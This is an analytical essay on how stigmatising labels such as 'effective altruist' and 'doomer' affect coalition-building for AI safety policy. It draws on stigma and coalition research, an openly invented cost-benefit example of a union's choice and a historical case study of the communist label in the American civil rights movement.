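# Stigma, coalition-building and policy uptake in AI safety advocacy

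## Stigma, coalitions and the labels attached to AI safety

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to win laws and company practices that reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its advocates work in policy institutes, protest groups, university centres and some AI companies, and their demands range from safety tests before a new model's release to a halt in building more powerful ones. Opponents call them "effective altruists" and "doomers", including many who fit neither description. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it was an early funder of AI safety work. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks advanced AI may destroy humanity.

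Labels can have practical consequences for AI safety advocates. A union may stay out of a campaign because of who else is in it, or a legislator's staff may stop returning calls. Advocates who fear this can drop the label, deny it, hide it or stand by it, and they disagree about which is wise. Sociologists who study stigma and political scientists who study coalitions have researched both these effects and the responses to them, though mostly in other groups.

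### What a stigma is

The modern use of the word "stigma" goes back to Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), which defined it as a deeply discrediting attribute that reduces its bearer in other people's minds from a whole and usual person to a tainted one. But the same attribute can disgrace one person and be ordinary in another, so Goffman described stigma as a relation between an attribute and a stereotype. One of his examples is a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder for anyone who knew him before going into a public library. Similarly, years spent in EA groups count in a candidate's favour with some AI safety funders but may embarrass the same person in a congressional office. Goffman counted rigid beliefs and radical political behaviour among the "blemishes of individual character", and both AI labels fit that category.

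He also distinguished discredited people, who assume that others already know about their stigma and have to manage the awkwardness, from discreditable people, who assume that others don't know and have to manage information about it. A group whose founder made a career in EA is discredited in this sense. A think tank with one EA grant in its accounts is discreditable, and an opponent who reads the accounts can make it discredited by exposing the grant.

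Stigma also spreads to people close to the person who bears it. The spouse of a mental patient and the daughter of a former convict share some of the discredit, which Goffman called courtesy stigma, or stigma by association. He reprinted a letter to a newspaper advice column from a twelve-year-old girl whose father had been in prison, and whose classmates avoided her because their mothers feared for their reputations. Goffman thought the effect weakens with each step away from the original bearer, but it gives people a reason to avoid or end such ties. A coalition has to fear the same avoidance, though his evidence consists of memoirs, letters and case reports about individuals and families, and applying it to unions and think tanks is an analogy that needs testing.

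Link and Phelan's *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001) focuses more than Goffman does on the people who stigmatise. On their account, stigma exists when people label a difference, link it to a negative stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and treat the labelled people as lower in status or discriminate against them. The labellers must also have enough power for this to have consequences. Link and Phelan chose the word "label" because "mark" and "attribute" suggest something in the person, whereas a label is attached by someone else. The word also leaves open whether the description is true. For example, women whose neighbours called them witches were stigmatised even though they were not witches.

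Link and Phelan's "Conceptualizing Stigma" illustrates why power matters with patients in a psychiatric programme who call some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. Every part of stigma is present except the consequences, because the patients control nothing that the staff need. A label therefore stigmatises people only if those who use it can spread it through the culture, get the stereotype accepted, keep the labelled group separate, and control access to things that matter, such as jobs or housing. In politics, the equivalents would be committee hearings, contracts and endorsements.

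Link and Phelan's condition about power makes it harder to call effective altruists stigmatised. Without that condition, they warn, the concept would stretch to lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors, and a movement with billionaire donors and friends in the leading AI companies looks more like those groups than like a powerless one. But power varies by setting, so whether the label does harm has to be established in each one. An academic's insult may not affect an EA-funded institute's standing with its donors but may damage it considerably with another academic, and a committee chairman who repeats the insult can keep the institute from testifying.

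### Why organisations join coalitions

A coalition is a group of separate organisations that act together for a shared goal while keeping their own identities. In *Social movement coalitions*, a review of the sociological research, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) explain that movements want coalitions because showing wide support is one of the few kinds of power they have. In campaigns against utility privatisation and austerity in El Salvador and Costa Rica, unions did better when they built broad coalitions. One of these coalitions included students, teachers, church parishes, environmental groups and peasant federations.

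The review finds five things that help coalitions form: personal ties across organisations, suitable organisational structures, compatible ideas and identities, a political threat or opportunity, and resources. Personal ties matter a great deal. The past collaborations and acquaintances of five activists explain much of who joined Win Without War, the American coalition against the invasion of Iraq. Agreement on ideas matters less when the alliance is loose. In the clean food movement of the late nineteenth century, groups campaigned for the same thing for different reasons: Western farmers feared Eastern big business, temperance women believed that impure food led to drink, and the National Consumers' League spoke of women's duty to protect the household. By that precedent, a union could support a law on AI testing without believing that AI could end the human race.

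Coalitions also have drawbacks. A rich partner may take control, or its poorer allies may adapt to suit it. Van Dyke and Amos describe how the Ogoni people of Nigeria played down their main goal, indigenous rights and autonomy, and talked about pollution and economic exploitation instead, because that won them the support of Greenpeace and the Sierra Club. Their review contains little about reputation. For a fuller treatment of benefits and drawbacks, they refer readers to political science, particularly Hojnacki's *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997). In Hojnacki's model, a group weighs how far an alliance would improve its chances over working alone against its wish to keep a distinct identity among other groups and in politics. She analysed groups' actual decisions statistically, with interviews as a supplement, and found that the benefits were substantial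 when an organisation that others thought pivotal had joined, or when a group saw strong organised opposition. Groups with a narrow interest in the issue, or whose potential allies had little to offer, tended to find the drawbacks too great. Later political scientists list damage to reputation as a drawback of alliances, alongside the loss of autonomy.

A small example shows how a label enters this calculation. All its numbers are invented. A union is deciding whether to join a coalition behind a state AI safety bill, and one member of the coalition runs on EA money. The union values the bill's passage at 100 units and thinks that its own support would raise the chance of passage from 30 to 40 per cent, an expected gain of 10. Sharing decisions with partners costs it 3. If its members or its friends in the legislature notice the EA tie, it loses 20 units of standing. Write *v* for the chance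 that they notice:

net benefit of joining = 10 − 3 − 20*v* = 7 − 20*v*

The union joins as long as *v* is below 0.35, so it joins if hardly anyone knows about the tie. If an advertising campaign then makes the tie notorious, the union leaves, even though the bill, the partner and the union's opinion of both have not changed.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Expected gain | Autonomy cost | Expected loss of standing | Net | Decision |
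|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure tie, *v* = 0.1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | +5 | joins |
| Notorious tie, *v* = 0.6 | 10 | 3 | 12 | −5 | stays out |
| Notorious tie, but the union's support adds 25 percentage points | 25 | 3 | 12 | +10 | joins |
| Obscure tie, but the union values the bill at only 40 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | stays out |

A union stays out in two of these rows, in one because of the label and in the other because the bill is weak, but an onlooker who sees only that it stayed out cannot tell which reason applied. A campaign that raises *v* may also raise the gain, so attacking a coalition's most embarrassing member can break up the coalition or unite it more firmly. Hojnacki found that groups have more reason to combine when they perceive a strong organised opponent, and Van Dyke and Amos report many cases in which a threat brought estranged groups together.

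### Ways of managing a label

Five responses recur:

- Conceal: leave the tie or the funder unmentioned, and hope that nobody looks.
- Distance: deny the tie in public, or cut it.
- Rename: keep the people and the aims, and give them a name without a history.
- Disclose and defend: state the tie before an opponent does, and argue that there is nothing wrong with it.
- Dilute: build a coalition so broad that the labelled group is one member among many.

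Each has a drawback that is easy to predict from the older research. Concealment makes discovery less likely but more damaging, because the group then faces a charge of deceit as well as the original one. An opponent can call the whole campaign astroturf, a show of grassroots support paid for by a hidden sponsor. Distancing may work less well than people hope, because a group that renounces EA confirms that there was something to renounce. Goffman observed that others often come to see someone who repairs a blemish as a person with a record of having had it.

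Renaming has worked at least once. Goffman quotes a member of the New York League for the Hard of Hearing, whose staff stopped using the word "deaf" in their letters and speeches until, by her account, the city began to do the same. But the league had no organised enemy. Link and Phelan argue that when a powerful group wants to keep another group down, blocking one method gives it a motive to use a different one, and a determined opponent can attach the old stereotype to the new name within weeks.

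Disclosure sets *v* at 1. In the invented example, disclosure is worthwhile only if candour reduces the loss of standing from 20 to below 7. Dilution is supposed to make the tie harmless, but it requires partners who have already accepted that tie, and the first to join bear the most risk.

### How the two names became terms of attack

Effective altruism started with charity. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Typical early causes were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. AI became a major cause, particularly among "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.

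*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy also supported university centres, think tanks and safety nonprofits. *High Tech, High Minded*, an essay sympathetic to the movement in the student magazine Brown Political Review, traces most of Open Philanthropy's funds to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A critic could therefore link many AI safety organisations to the same two donors through a single grant-maker.

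The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had been the movement's most famous donor and said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. AI safety was among the causes his foundation supported. Goffman noted that when one bearer of a stigma makes news, a little of the credit or discredit passes to all the others. In this case a great deal of discredit passed to the rest of the movement, at least among people who followed the story, and pollsters have since tried to measure how many did. The fraud bore on whether the movement's leaders were good judges of the people whose money they took, but not on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

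Internet forums had used "doomer" for people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and the word spread to AI debates as warnings of extinction reached the front pages in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatures. Accelerationists used "doomer" most eagerly, especially a loose online movement that sought faster technological growth and called itself effective accelerationism to mock effective altruism. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in the same spirit, which put "existential risk" and "tech ethics" in the same list of hostile ideas.

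The two labels merged the following month. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA organisations, and hostile commentators described the dismissal as an attempt by doomers to wreck the company. There was little evidence for this. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, wrote that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The story still gave investors and politicians who had never heard of longtermism a reason to be wary of people who believed in it.

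In Link and Phelan's terms, the label still lacked much of its power in 2023. The founders, investors and professors who used it could damage a reputation in their own circles, but they didn't control a legislature. By September 2026, Scribner reports, senior US officials had started using it.

### What the critics object to

Much of the criticism consists of arguments, and someone who avoids EA because they accept those arguments is not showing prejudice. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that AI ethics scholars make about the AI safety camp, together with the replies. AI ethics here means the study of harms such as bias, discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. Bristow and colleagues regard the two camps as stereotypes and want to break them up, so their paper lists complaints in circulation but doesn't measure how many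 people hold them.

Many of the charges against AI safety advocates concern speculation. Critics of the pause letter said it put imagined disasters ahead of harms that the industry was already causing. They complained that safety advocates did not explain how AI would cause extinction, put probabilities on catastrophes without evidence, and drew bad analogies with nuclear weapons. Safety advocates answered that AI's abilities were growing unpredictably, that nobody had a method for keeping such systems to human goals, and that their critics preferred insults to counter-arguments. Part of the critics' case rested on a low opinion of language models, which some dismissed as "spicy autocorrect". The models released since have made that opinion hard to defend, but the demand for an explanation of how capable systems would cause extinction does not depend on it.

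The complaint about narrow membership is easier to check. Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 68.8 per cent were male, 75 per cent white and 70 per cent left-leaning, with an average age of 32.4. Ethics scholars infer that such a group will misjudge what matters to people unlike its members and overlook harms that fall mainly on minorities. That inference is disputable, but a church or trade union that finds nobody like its own members in the group has some reason to hesitate, independent of any propaganda.

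The ethics side says that EA money has placed sympathetic people in influential posts, framed government policy around extinction, and drawn attention and funds away from present harms. Some on the safety side dispute that there is any such imbalance. Brown Political Review defends Open Philanthropy as a grantmaker that has no financial stake in the results and supports groups calling for rules likely to cut AI companies' profits. This answers the suspicion of greed but not the worry about independence, because ten organisations with one funder are weaker evidence of broad support than ten with separate funders, however honest the one funder is.

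Some scholars go further and trace the whole safety agenda to TESCREAL, their acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and which they see as rooted in eugenics. Others reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI disaster would be worthwhile whatever else its advocates believed. The second reply is logically correct but less useful in politics, where people judge proposals they have no time to study by using information about who backs them, known as a source cue.

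Ethics scholars suspect that talk of extinction serves the AI companies, but the substantive objections from the right are nearly the reverse. Accelerationists suspect that such talk will stifle the companies. They also argue that delay harms people by postponing cures and prosperity, and that heavy rules protect the largest companies from competition. Scribner adds the Trump administration's argument that caution would let China pull ahead.

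The quarrel with the ethics scholars was probably the safety movement's first serious loss of allies. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust the companies, want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals, so they agree on more than the farmers and the temperance women did. They also find that the camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which leads to disputes about money and urgency. Even in this case, where contempt for the label is obvious, it is hard to say how much it divides the camps.

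### Four explanations for every outcome

When a labelled movement loses, it is hard to tell whether the label caused the loss. Suppose a bill dies in committee after its opponents have spent a month calling its supporters doomers. The label may have killed it. Legislators may also have disliked what the bill demanded and would have rejected it whoever proposed it. The opponents' donations and lobbying may have decided the outcome regardless of the label. Or an election, a recession or a scandal may have changed everyone's position at once. The question in each case is whether the outcome would have been different if people without the label had made the same demand, against the same opposition spending and in the same month.

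In a 1987 experiment that Link and Phelan describe, researchers gave people a description of a man and told a random half of them that he was a former mental patient and the rest that he had been treated for back pain. Respondents' beliefs about the dangerousness of mental patients predicted whether they rejected the former mental patient, but not how they treated the man with back pain. Since only the label differed between the two groups, the label caused this difference.

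Legislatures do not run such trials, so the evidence there is indirect. If the demand was the obstacle, objectors should name specific clauses, and some should drop their opposition when the sponsor amends those clauses. If the label was the obstacle, allies should leave when the tie becomes public even though the text has not changed, and groups without the tie should get a better hearing for the same request. Events in the news should help or hurt labelled and unlabelled advocates alike. The effect of money is the hardest to separate from that of the label, because money also buys publicity for the label. In the union's calculation, an advertising budget raises *v* from 0.1 to 0.6. Where opponents spent heavily on publicising the label, separating the two means asking whether the same amount spent on attacking the bill's contents would have worked as well.

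The effect of a label can also differ by stage of policy uptake, since a demand has to pass through a hearing, a bill, a vote, a signature and then enforcement. A group may lose its seat at the hearing because of a label without any effect on the vote, because a better-placed ally makes the same request.

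## The communist label in the American civil rights movement

For two decades after the Second World War, defenders of segregation in the United States called their opponents communists. The charge was more dangerous than most political insults because congressional committees could summon people to answer it and the Attorney General kept a list of organisations he considered subversive. It was sometimes true. The Communist Party had recruited Black workers and defended Black prisoners since the early 1930s, and many civil rights activists had joined it or worked with its members. Civil rights and union leaders handled the label in several ways. Congress had passed the main laws they wanted by 1965, so the later results of each choice are on record.

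### The CIO expels its left wing

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a union federation of the 1930s, organised whole factories, including unskilled workers. Its constitution, which Stepan-Norris and Zeitlin quote in *Left Out*, committed it to organise workers "regardless of race, creed, color or nationality". Communists were among its most skilled organisers, according to the encyclopaedia article *CIO Anticommunist Drive*, and two of the three national officers of the United Electrical Workers (UE) were communists who always denied belonging to the party.

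This alliance lasted through the war. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 then barred unions from using the federal labour board unless their officers swore they were not communists. In 1948 several left-led unions supported Henry Wallace's third-party run for president, while the CIO supported Harry Truman. In May 1949 the CIO's president, Philip Murray, told twelve left-led unions to follow the federation's anticommunist policy or face expulsion. At the autumn convention in Cleveland, an overwhelming majority of the 600 delegates approved amendments barring communists, according to Case Western Reserve University's *CIO (PURGE) CONVENTION*. The CIO expelled UE and the Farm Equipment Workers at once. It also took steps against ten more unions, which *It's CIO vs. CP* (1949), a report in Labor Action, a left-wing paper hostile to the Communist Party, called the start of their removal. The CIO eventually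 expelled eleven unions, which had 750,000 members according to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of a collection of essays about them.

It is hard to say how much of this was stigma. The expelled unions had defied the CIO over Wallace and the Marshall Plan of aid to Europe, and a federation may reasonably expel members who campaign against its candidate. But Haskell (1950), a Trotskyist who disliked the communists, noticed that the CIO's statements to the press never tried to show that the unions' leaders had imposed their policies on the members by force or fraud. The CIO objected to where the policies came from. It had also known about its communists for over ten years, but associating with them had become more damaging since 1945.

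The CIO lost members through the expulsions. It chartered a new union, the International Union of Electrical Workers (IUE), to replace UE in its factories, and the two fought for years over the same workers. Koch, in *Anti-Communism in the American Labor Movements*, considers the expulsions decisive for the federation's later development and describes the earlier CIO as relatively democratic and controlled by its members. The expulsions also made the CIO more respectable to the Truman administration and to the older, more conservative American Federation of Labor (AFL), with which it merged in 1955. The CIO did not win the repeal of Taft-Hartley, the legislative change it most wanted.

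### Korstad and Lichtenstein's lost movement

Some historians think that civil rights suffered much more than the CIO did. Robert Korstad and Nelson Lichtenstein argued this in *Opportunities Found and Lost* (1988), drawing on Detroit and on Winston-Salem, North Carolina, where the R. J. Reynolds company ran the largest tobacco factory in the world. On 17 June 1943 workers there, most of them Black women, began a sit-down strike. The strike led to the creation of Local 22 of the Food, Tobacco, Agricultural and Allied Workers, a union the CIO later expelled. Some of the local's leaders were communists. Its allies included a few hundred white workers and much of the rest of the city's Black population, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Tobacco Unionism historical marker* (2024).

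Besides bargaining over wages, Local 22 registered voters, who in 1947 helped elect a Black minister to the city's governing board. The local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's largest civil rights organisation, grew from 11 members in 1942 to nearly 2,000 in 1946.

Korstad and Lichtenstein generalise from these local cases to the whole country. Wartime labour shortages and federal protection let Black workers organise, and their unions then supplied civil rights politics with money, meeting halls and large numbers of people. After the war, anticommunism separated these unions from liberals and from the Black middle class, while employers used accusations of communism to weaken them at work. The loss of the unions removed the base for that kind of politics. The mass protest that returned in the mid-1950s came from churches and colleges,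 with weaker ties to organised labour and, on this account, less to offer on jobs and wages. Hall's *The Long Civil Rights Movement and the Political Uses of the Past* (2005) treats the labour-based struggle of the 1940s as the movement's "decisive first phase". An essay on the history site Bunk goes further, claiming that the anticommunist campaign delayed the fall of segregation by a decade or more.

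The end of Local 22 supports part of this argument. The workers voted the union out in 1950, and ANCHOR's *Piedmont Leaf Tobacco Plant*, a North Carolina history page, lists fear of communist infiltration among the reasons the CIO failed in the South. But it also lists racial tension, infighting between union factions and the mechanisation of the factories. Reynolds could replace workers with machines whatever their leaders believed, and the CIO itself had put a rival union on the ballot in Winston-Salem. Blaming the label for the whole loss would require evidence that Local 22 would otherwise have survived mechanisation.

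Other historians doubt that the labour movement was as promising as the Winston-Salem case suggests. Ayers (2014), in *The 1935 Labour Dispute at the Amsterdam News*, examined an eleven-week dispute at a Harlem newspaper, which the staff won with help from across Black political life. But the paper's next owners dismissed the union's instigators, and the alliance hid disagreements about working with white unions, which also troubled later campaigns. All of this happened well before the Cold War. Ayers also cites Stephen Tuck and Kevin Kruse, who find the evidence for a mass civil rights mobilisation during the war thinner than it first appears. Arnesen, in *Up from Exclusion*, surveys historians who found wide gaps between the CIO's racial ideals and its practice, and who saw the AFL as little more than a way to reserve jobs for white men.

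### The NAACP's resolution and Berg's defence

The NAACP had a different problem from the CIO. Communists controlled few of its branches, and the party had attacked it for years as a tool of capitalism, but its leaders still worried. In 1949 William Patterson of the Civil Rights Congress, a communist-led group, asked in the name of "unity" for a place in a mobilisation the NAACP was organising in Washington. Roy Wilkins, then the NAACP's acting secretary, refused. In his answer, reprinted in an NAACP pamphlet of June 1956, he said that kind of cooperation would be "a distinct handicap" because the far left would drop civil rights whenever the party line changed.

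In June 1950 the NAACP's annual convention in Boston told the board to investigate communist infiltration and, if necessary, to "lift the charter and expel any unit" under communist or other outside political control. The resolution covers branches and requires findings before the board acts. Critics have nevertheless read it as the start of a purge, and as proof that the NAACP had become the left wing of McCarthyism.

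Manfred Berg disagrees, first in German in *Schwarze Bürgerrechte und liberaler Antikommunismus* (2003) and then in English in *Black civil rights and liberal anticommunism* (2007). Berg concludes from the NAACP's own records that it carried out no McCarthy-style purges, largely kept to its liberal principles, and struggled to keep civil rights on the agenda when Black leaders had to choose between joining the anticommunists and being marginalized or prosecuted. If he is right, the NAACP's distancing was mostly a public declaration and led to the loss of few members, whereas the CIO cut off hundreds of thousands. The NAACP's membership did fall steeply around 1949, but the association had just doubled its minimum dues, which was reason enough for many low-paid members to leave.

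Fear was only part of the reason for the declaration. In *The traditions of African-American anti-communism*, Arnesen traces hostility to communism among Black Americans back several decades before the Cold War and regards much of it as principled. A. Philip Randolph, who led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters and had been president of the National Negro Congress, resigned from the congress in 1940 because communists dominated it. Rivalry could also be a motive alongside principle. In 1941, almost a decade before the Boston resolution, the NAACP's secretary, Walter White, used the label against a competitor, John P. Davis of the National Negro Congress. White was annoyed that the governor of Michigan had invited Davis to a conference on Black employment. Ayers quotes the letter in which White asked a colleague whether one of Davis's supporters knew of the widespread belief that Davis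 was a communist.

The NAACP's treatment of its co-founder W. E. B. Du Bois was equally mixed. The board dismissed him in 1948 after he attacked Truman's foreign policy. When the federal government later indicted him for his peace campaigning, an NAACP conference in Atlanta passed a resolution supporting him. Labor Action's report on the association's 1949 convention noted that William Hastie and other leaders spoke against witch hunts. It described these leaders as more far-sighted than Wilkins's "nervous partisans".

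Berg disagrees with Korstad and Lichtenstein less about facts than their reputations suggest. Anticommunism could have helped to destroy a civil rights movement in Local 22 even if the NAACP purged hardly anyone, because Reynolds, Congress and the CIO were the ones who destroyed it. They disagree about whether the NAACP had a better option. The evidence on that question comes from comparing the NAACP with organisations that took the other course. The Attorney General's list included the National Negro Congress, the Civil Rights Congress and the Southern Conference for Human Welfare, and American Heritage's *Truman and Civil Rights* says that the administration's hostility did much to cripple them. All three had closed by 1956, while the NAACP, which was never on the list, survived.

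The resolution probably does not explain all of that difference, since the NAACP was also older and larger, and was in fact independent of the party. The Southern Conference Educational Fund refused to exclude communists and survived, but it stayed small. The essay *SCEF Southern Radicals* (2021) argues that the stigma on such groups lasted long enough to influence what scholars wrote about them.

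Distancing did not stop segregationists from using the label. By 1956 the NAACP was complaining that they called it "Communist-dominated", or found officers who had once belonged to a listed organisation and cited that as evidence. Alabama's courts then barred the NAACP from operating in the state for eight years on the ground that it had not registered properly, which fits Link and Phelan's warning that a powerful group will replace one method with another. But the association's record allowed it to quote J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, in its favour in the pamphlet, along with editorials from pro-segregation southern papers that disliked the NAACP but still said the communist charge was false. The NAACP picked these quotations, so they don't measure general opinion, but they show that some people outside the movement, including some who opposed it, accepted the denial.

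No one can show that the denial won votes in Congress. The mobilisation from which Wilkins excluded the communists brought more than 4,000 delegates to Washington in January 1950 to demand a fair-employment law, but Southern senators blocked the bill and would have done so whoever sponsored it. A lasting coalition of unions, churches and civil rights groups, the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, grew out of the meeting and lobbied for the laws of the 1960s. The NAACP later won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. According to Carol Anderson's review of Berg's *The Ticket to Freedom* (2005), the NAACP also supplied the bail money, lawyers and local branches that protesters needed when protest moved to the streets.

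The Cold War both helped and hindered the civil rights movement, which makes the harm done by anticommunism even harder to assess. Munro and Rocksborough-Smith (2009), in *Reframing Black Internationalism and Civil Rights during the Cold War*, contrast the views of two historians. Gerald Horne argues that Black Americans gained the right to eat in restaurants just as they were losing the union jobs that would have let them afford it. Jonathan Rosenberg answers that legal segregation, which reformers had fought for five decades, fell during the Cold War. According to *Rethinking the 1950s* (2013), it fell partly because competition with the Soviet Union in Asia and Africa made segregation embarrassing to Washington. A movement that described itself as patriotic could use that embarrassment more easily than one that sympathised with Moscow.

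### Bayard Rustin in 1960 and 1963

Bayard Rustin was an easier target than the NAACP. He had belonged to the Young Communist League until 1941 and gone to prison for refusing military service. In 1953 police in Pasadena, California, arrested him for having sex with men in a parked car, and he served sixty days in jail. He was also among the best organisers in the country. He went to Montgomery in 1956 to advise Martin Luther King Jr. during the bus boycott, and helped him plan the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), which King went on to lead.

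In the summer of 1960 King and Randolph were planning demonstrations at the two parties' presidential conventions, with Rustin doing much of the work. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., the congressman for Harlem, sent word that unless they called off the demonstrations, he would tell the press that King and Rustin were lovers, which was false. King wavered, Rustin offered to resign, and King let him go. Powell himself had links with the radical left in the 1930s. Ayers quotes his later explanation that he had "used everyone I thought might aid us".

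King avoided a scandal and kept the peace with the most powerful Black politician in Congress, but he lost his ablest adviser and some respect. The novelist James Baldwin wrote in *Harper's* the next year that King had lost moral credit with the young because of the episode. The demonstrations went ahead anyway because Randolph refused to give way.

Three years later Randolph and Rustin planned a march on Washington for jobs and freedom. When the heads of the main civil rights organisations met in New York in July 1963, Wilkins objected to Rustin as director, citing his communist past, prison term and arrest. Randolph offered to take the title if he could choose his deputy, and he chose Rustin. The leaders had therefore discussed the worst charges in private and accepted the risk eight weeks before the march.

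On 13 August Strom Thurmond, a segregationist senator from South Carolina, denounced Rustin in the Senate as a communist, a draft dodger and a homosexual, and entered the Pasadena arrest record into the *Congressional Record*. Randolph told reporters that the leaders had complete confidence in Rustin, and Wilkins also stood by him. About 250,000 people marched on 28 August. The march had ten chairmen by then, including a Protestant, a Catholic and a Jewish leader, and none withdrew over the speech.

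One ally, Patrick O'Boyle, the Catholic archbishop of Washington, did threaten to leave that week, over a speech by John Lewis of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee that attacked the government's civil rights bill as too weak. O'Boyle refused to give the opening prayer unless Lewis softened the speech. Lewis removed the passages he objected to, and O'Boyle stayed. Rustin's record had been public for two weeks, but O'Boyle had not made it a condition of taking part.

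The attacks of 1960 and 1963 differed too much to show that King was wrong in the first case and the leaders were right in the second. Powell was an ally whose help King needed, and he threatened King himself with a lie that would have been hard to disprove. Thurmond was an enemy whose vote the movement was never going to get, and his attack may even have helped to unite the leaders. Randolph was also an unusually good witness, because few people could accuse him of being naive about the communist party. He had publicly broken with the communists in 1940, yet Munro and Rocksborough-Smith point out that in 1959 he headed a march for integrated schools whose organisers included Rustin and another former communist, Jack O'Dell. The charge of communism was also losing its force by then. Keels's *To Be Black, Gifted and Red* quotes the historian Roger Wilkins as saying that the civil rights movement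 arose at about the time that anticommunism was fading as an issue.

The label had not faded everywhere. Seymour's *Cold War Anticommunism and the Defence of White Supremacy* reproduces a 1963 Ku Klux Klan advertisement from Georgia that connected King's organisation with the Communist Party. In July, the same summer that the leaders defended Rustin, King dropped O'Dell, who raised money for the SCLC. President Kennedy had personally asked him to drop O'Dell and another adviser, Stanley Levison, for the sake of the civil rights bill. King kept in touch with Levison through a go-between. In October Kennedy's brother Robert, the Attorney General, let the FBI tap King's telephones anyway. King gave way to a president whose bill he needed, though he had resisted the label when a senator with nothing to offer him used it.

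### The unions and the march

Several unions backed the march with money and people. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, was one of the ten chairmen, and his union paid much of the cost of the sound system. The Packinghouse Workers, Randolph's sleeping-car porters and New York's District 65, a union of shop and warehouse workers, also took part. So did the IUE, which the CIO had set up in 1949 to replace a union it considered communist. The IUE was evidently still willing to join a march led by a former communist.

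The AFL-CIO's executive council met on 12 August and declined to endorse the march, over the objections of Randolph and Reuther. It expressed sympathy with the march's aims and left each union to decide for itself. George Meany, the federation's president, feared disorder and thought lobbying would do more for the bill than a demonstration he couldn't control. Some of the building unions he depended on also kept Black workers out of their trades. The council didn't give Rustin's past as a reason, and it met the day before Thurmond spoke.

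Although the AFL-CIO refused to back the march, it lobbied for a ban on job discrimination, which the administration's original bill had left out and which became Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. How much credit it deserves is disputed. In *Lichtenstein's Fictions*, an essay in New Politics, Herbert Hill, a former labour director of the NAACP, dismisses the federation's claim as a myth and credits the civil rights movement and Black leaders, especially Wilkins and Randolph. But even he says that the federation's lobbyist joined the rest of the Leadership Conference in pressing the administration to change its mind. In 1965 the AFL-CIO funded the A. Philip Randolph Institute, which Rustin headed.

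The march's effect on the new laws is impossible to isolate. Kennedy had sent his bill to Congress in June, after the police in Birmingham, Alabama, had turned dogs and fire hoses on demonstrators. His murder in November gave his successor, Lyndon Johnson, a strong argument for passing it. Carson's *African-American Leadership and Mass Mobilization* credits the mass struggles of the early 1960s as a whole. The marchers had less success with their economic demands. They asked for a minimum wage of two dollars an hour, which Congress did not grant until 1974. This partly supports Korstad and Lichtenstein, who would expect a movement with weaker unions to do better on law than on wages. But a veteran anticommunist and a former communist had brought the wage demand into the largest march of the decade, which shows that the economic programme of the 1940s had not disappeared.

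Changes in funding are also hard to attribute to the communist label. Haines found that moderate civil rights groups' outside income rose as other groups became more militant, so a donor might have given to the NAACP because it kept its distance from communists or because the more militant groups alarmed the donor.

Other features of the case also limit what another movement can learn from it. Few labels have had a federal list and a police force behind them, and an organisation that risks only embarrassment has less reason to expel people than one that risks prosecution. Many of the people the CIO expelled did follow a party that took its line from Moscow. Rustin had left that party twenty-two years before the march, so a defence that worked for him might have failed for them. Any judgement of the results also depends on the date chosen. By the summer of 1950, the coalition that had shut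 out the communists had produced only a blocked bill. Fourteen years later, the Leadership Conference, which had grown out of that coalition, helped to pass the Civil Rights Act.

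## Testing and changing names: what surveys and experiments show

Very few Americans in 2025 had heard of effective altruism, whereas nearly every American in 1950 had heard of communism and had an opinion of it. An opponent who wanted to use effective altruism's name against a bill therefore had to explain it to most people first. Surveys can measure how many people know the names attached to AI safety and how much they like them. Whether people turn against a law when they learn that effective altruists support it is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments about political parties.

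### How many Americans know of effective altruism

People often claim to have heard of things that don't exist. Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose clients include several effective altruism (EA) bodies, surveyed about 5,600 US adults for the second wave of its Pulse tracking survey. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. The researchers therefore asked people who said they understood EA to explain it. They estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of adults could at least allude to its main ideas, and fewer than 1 per cent could refer to them clearly.

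Awareness was already this low before FTX collapsed. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a baseline survey of 6,130 Americans in April 2022. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) reports that in October 2023 about 16 per cent would claim to know of EA, 3 per cent would pass basic checks and 1 per cent would pass a stricter test. These figures were roughly in line with the 2022 polling. Neither the FTX fraud nor the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 made the movement widely known.

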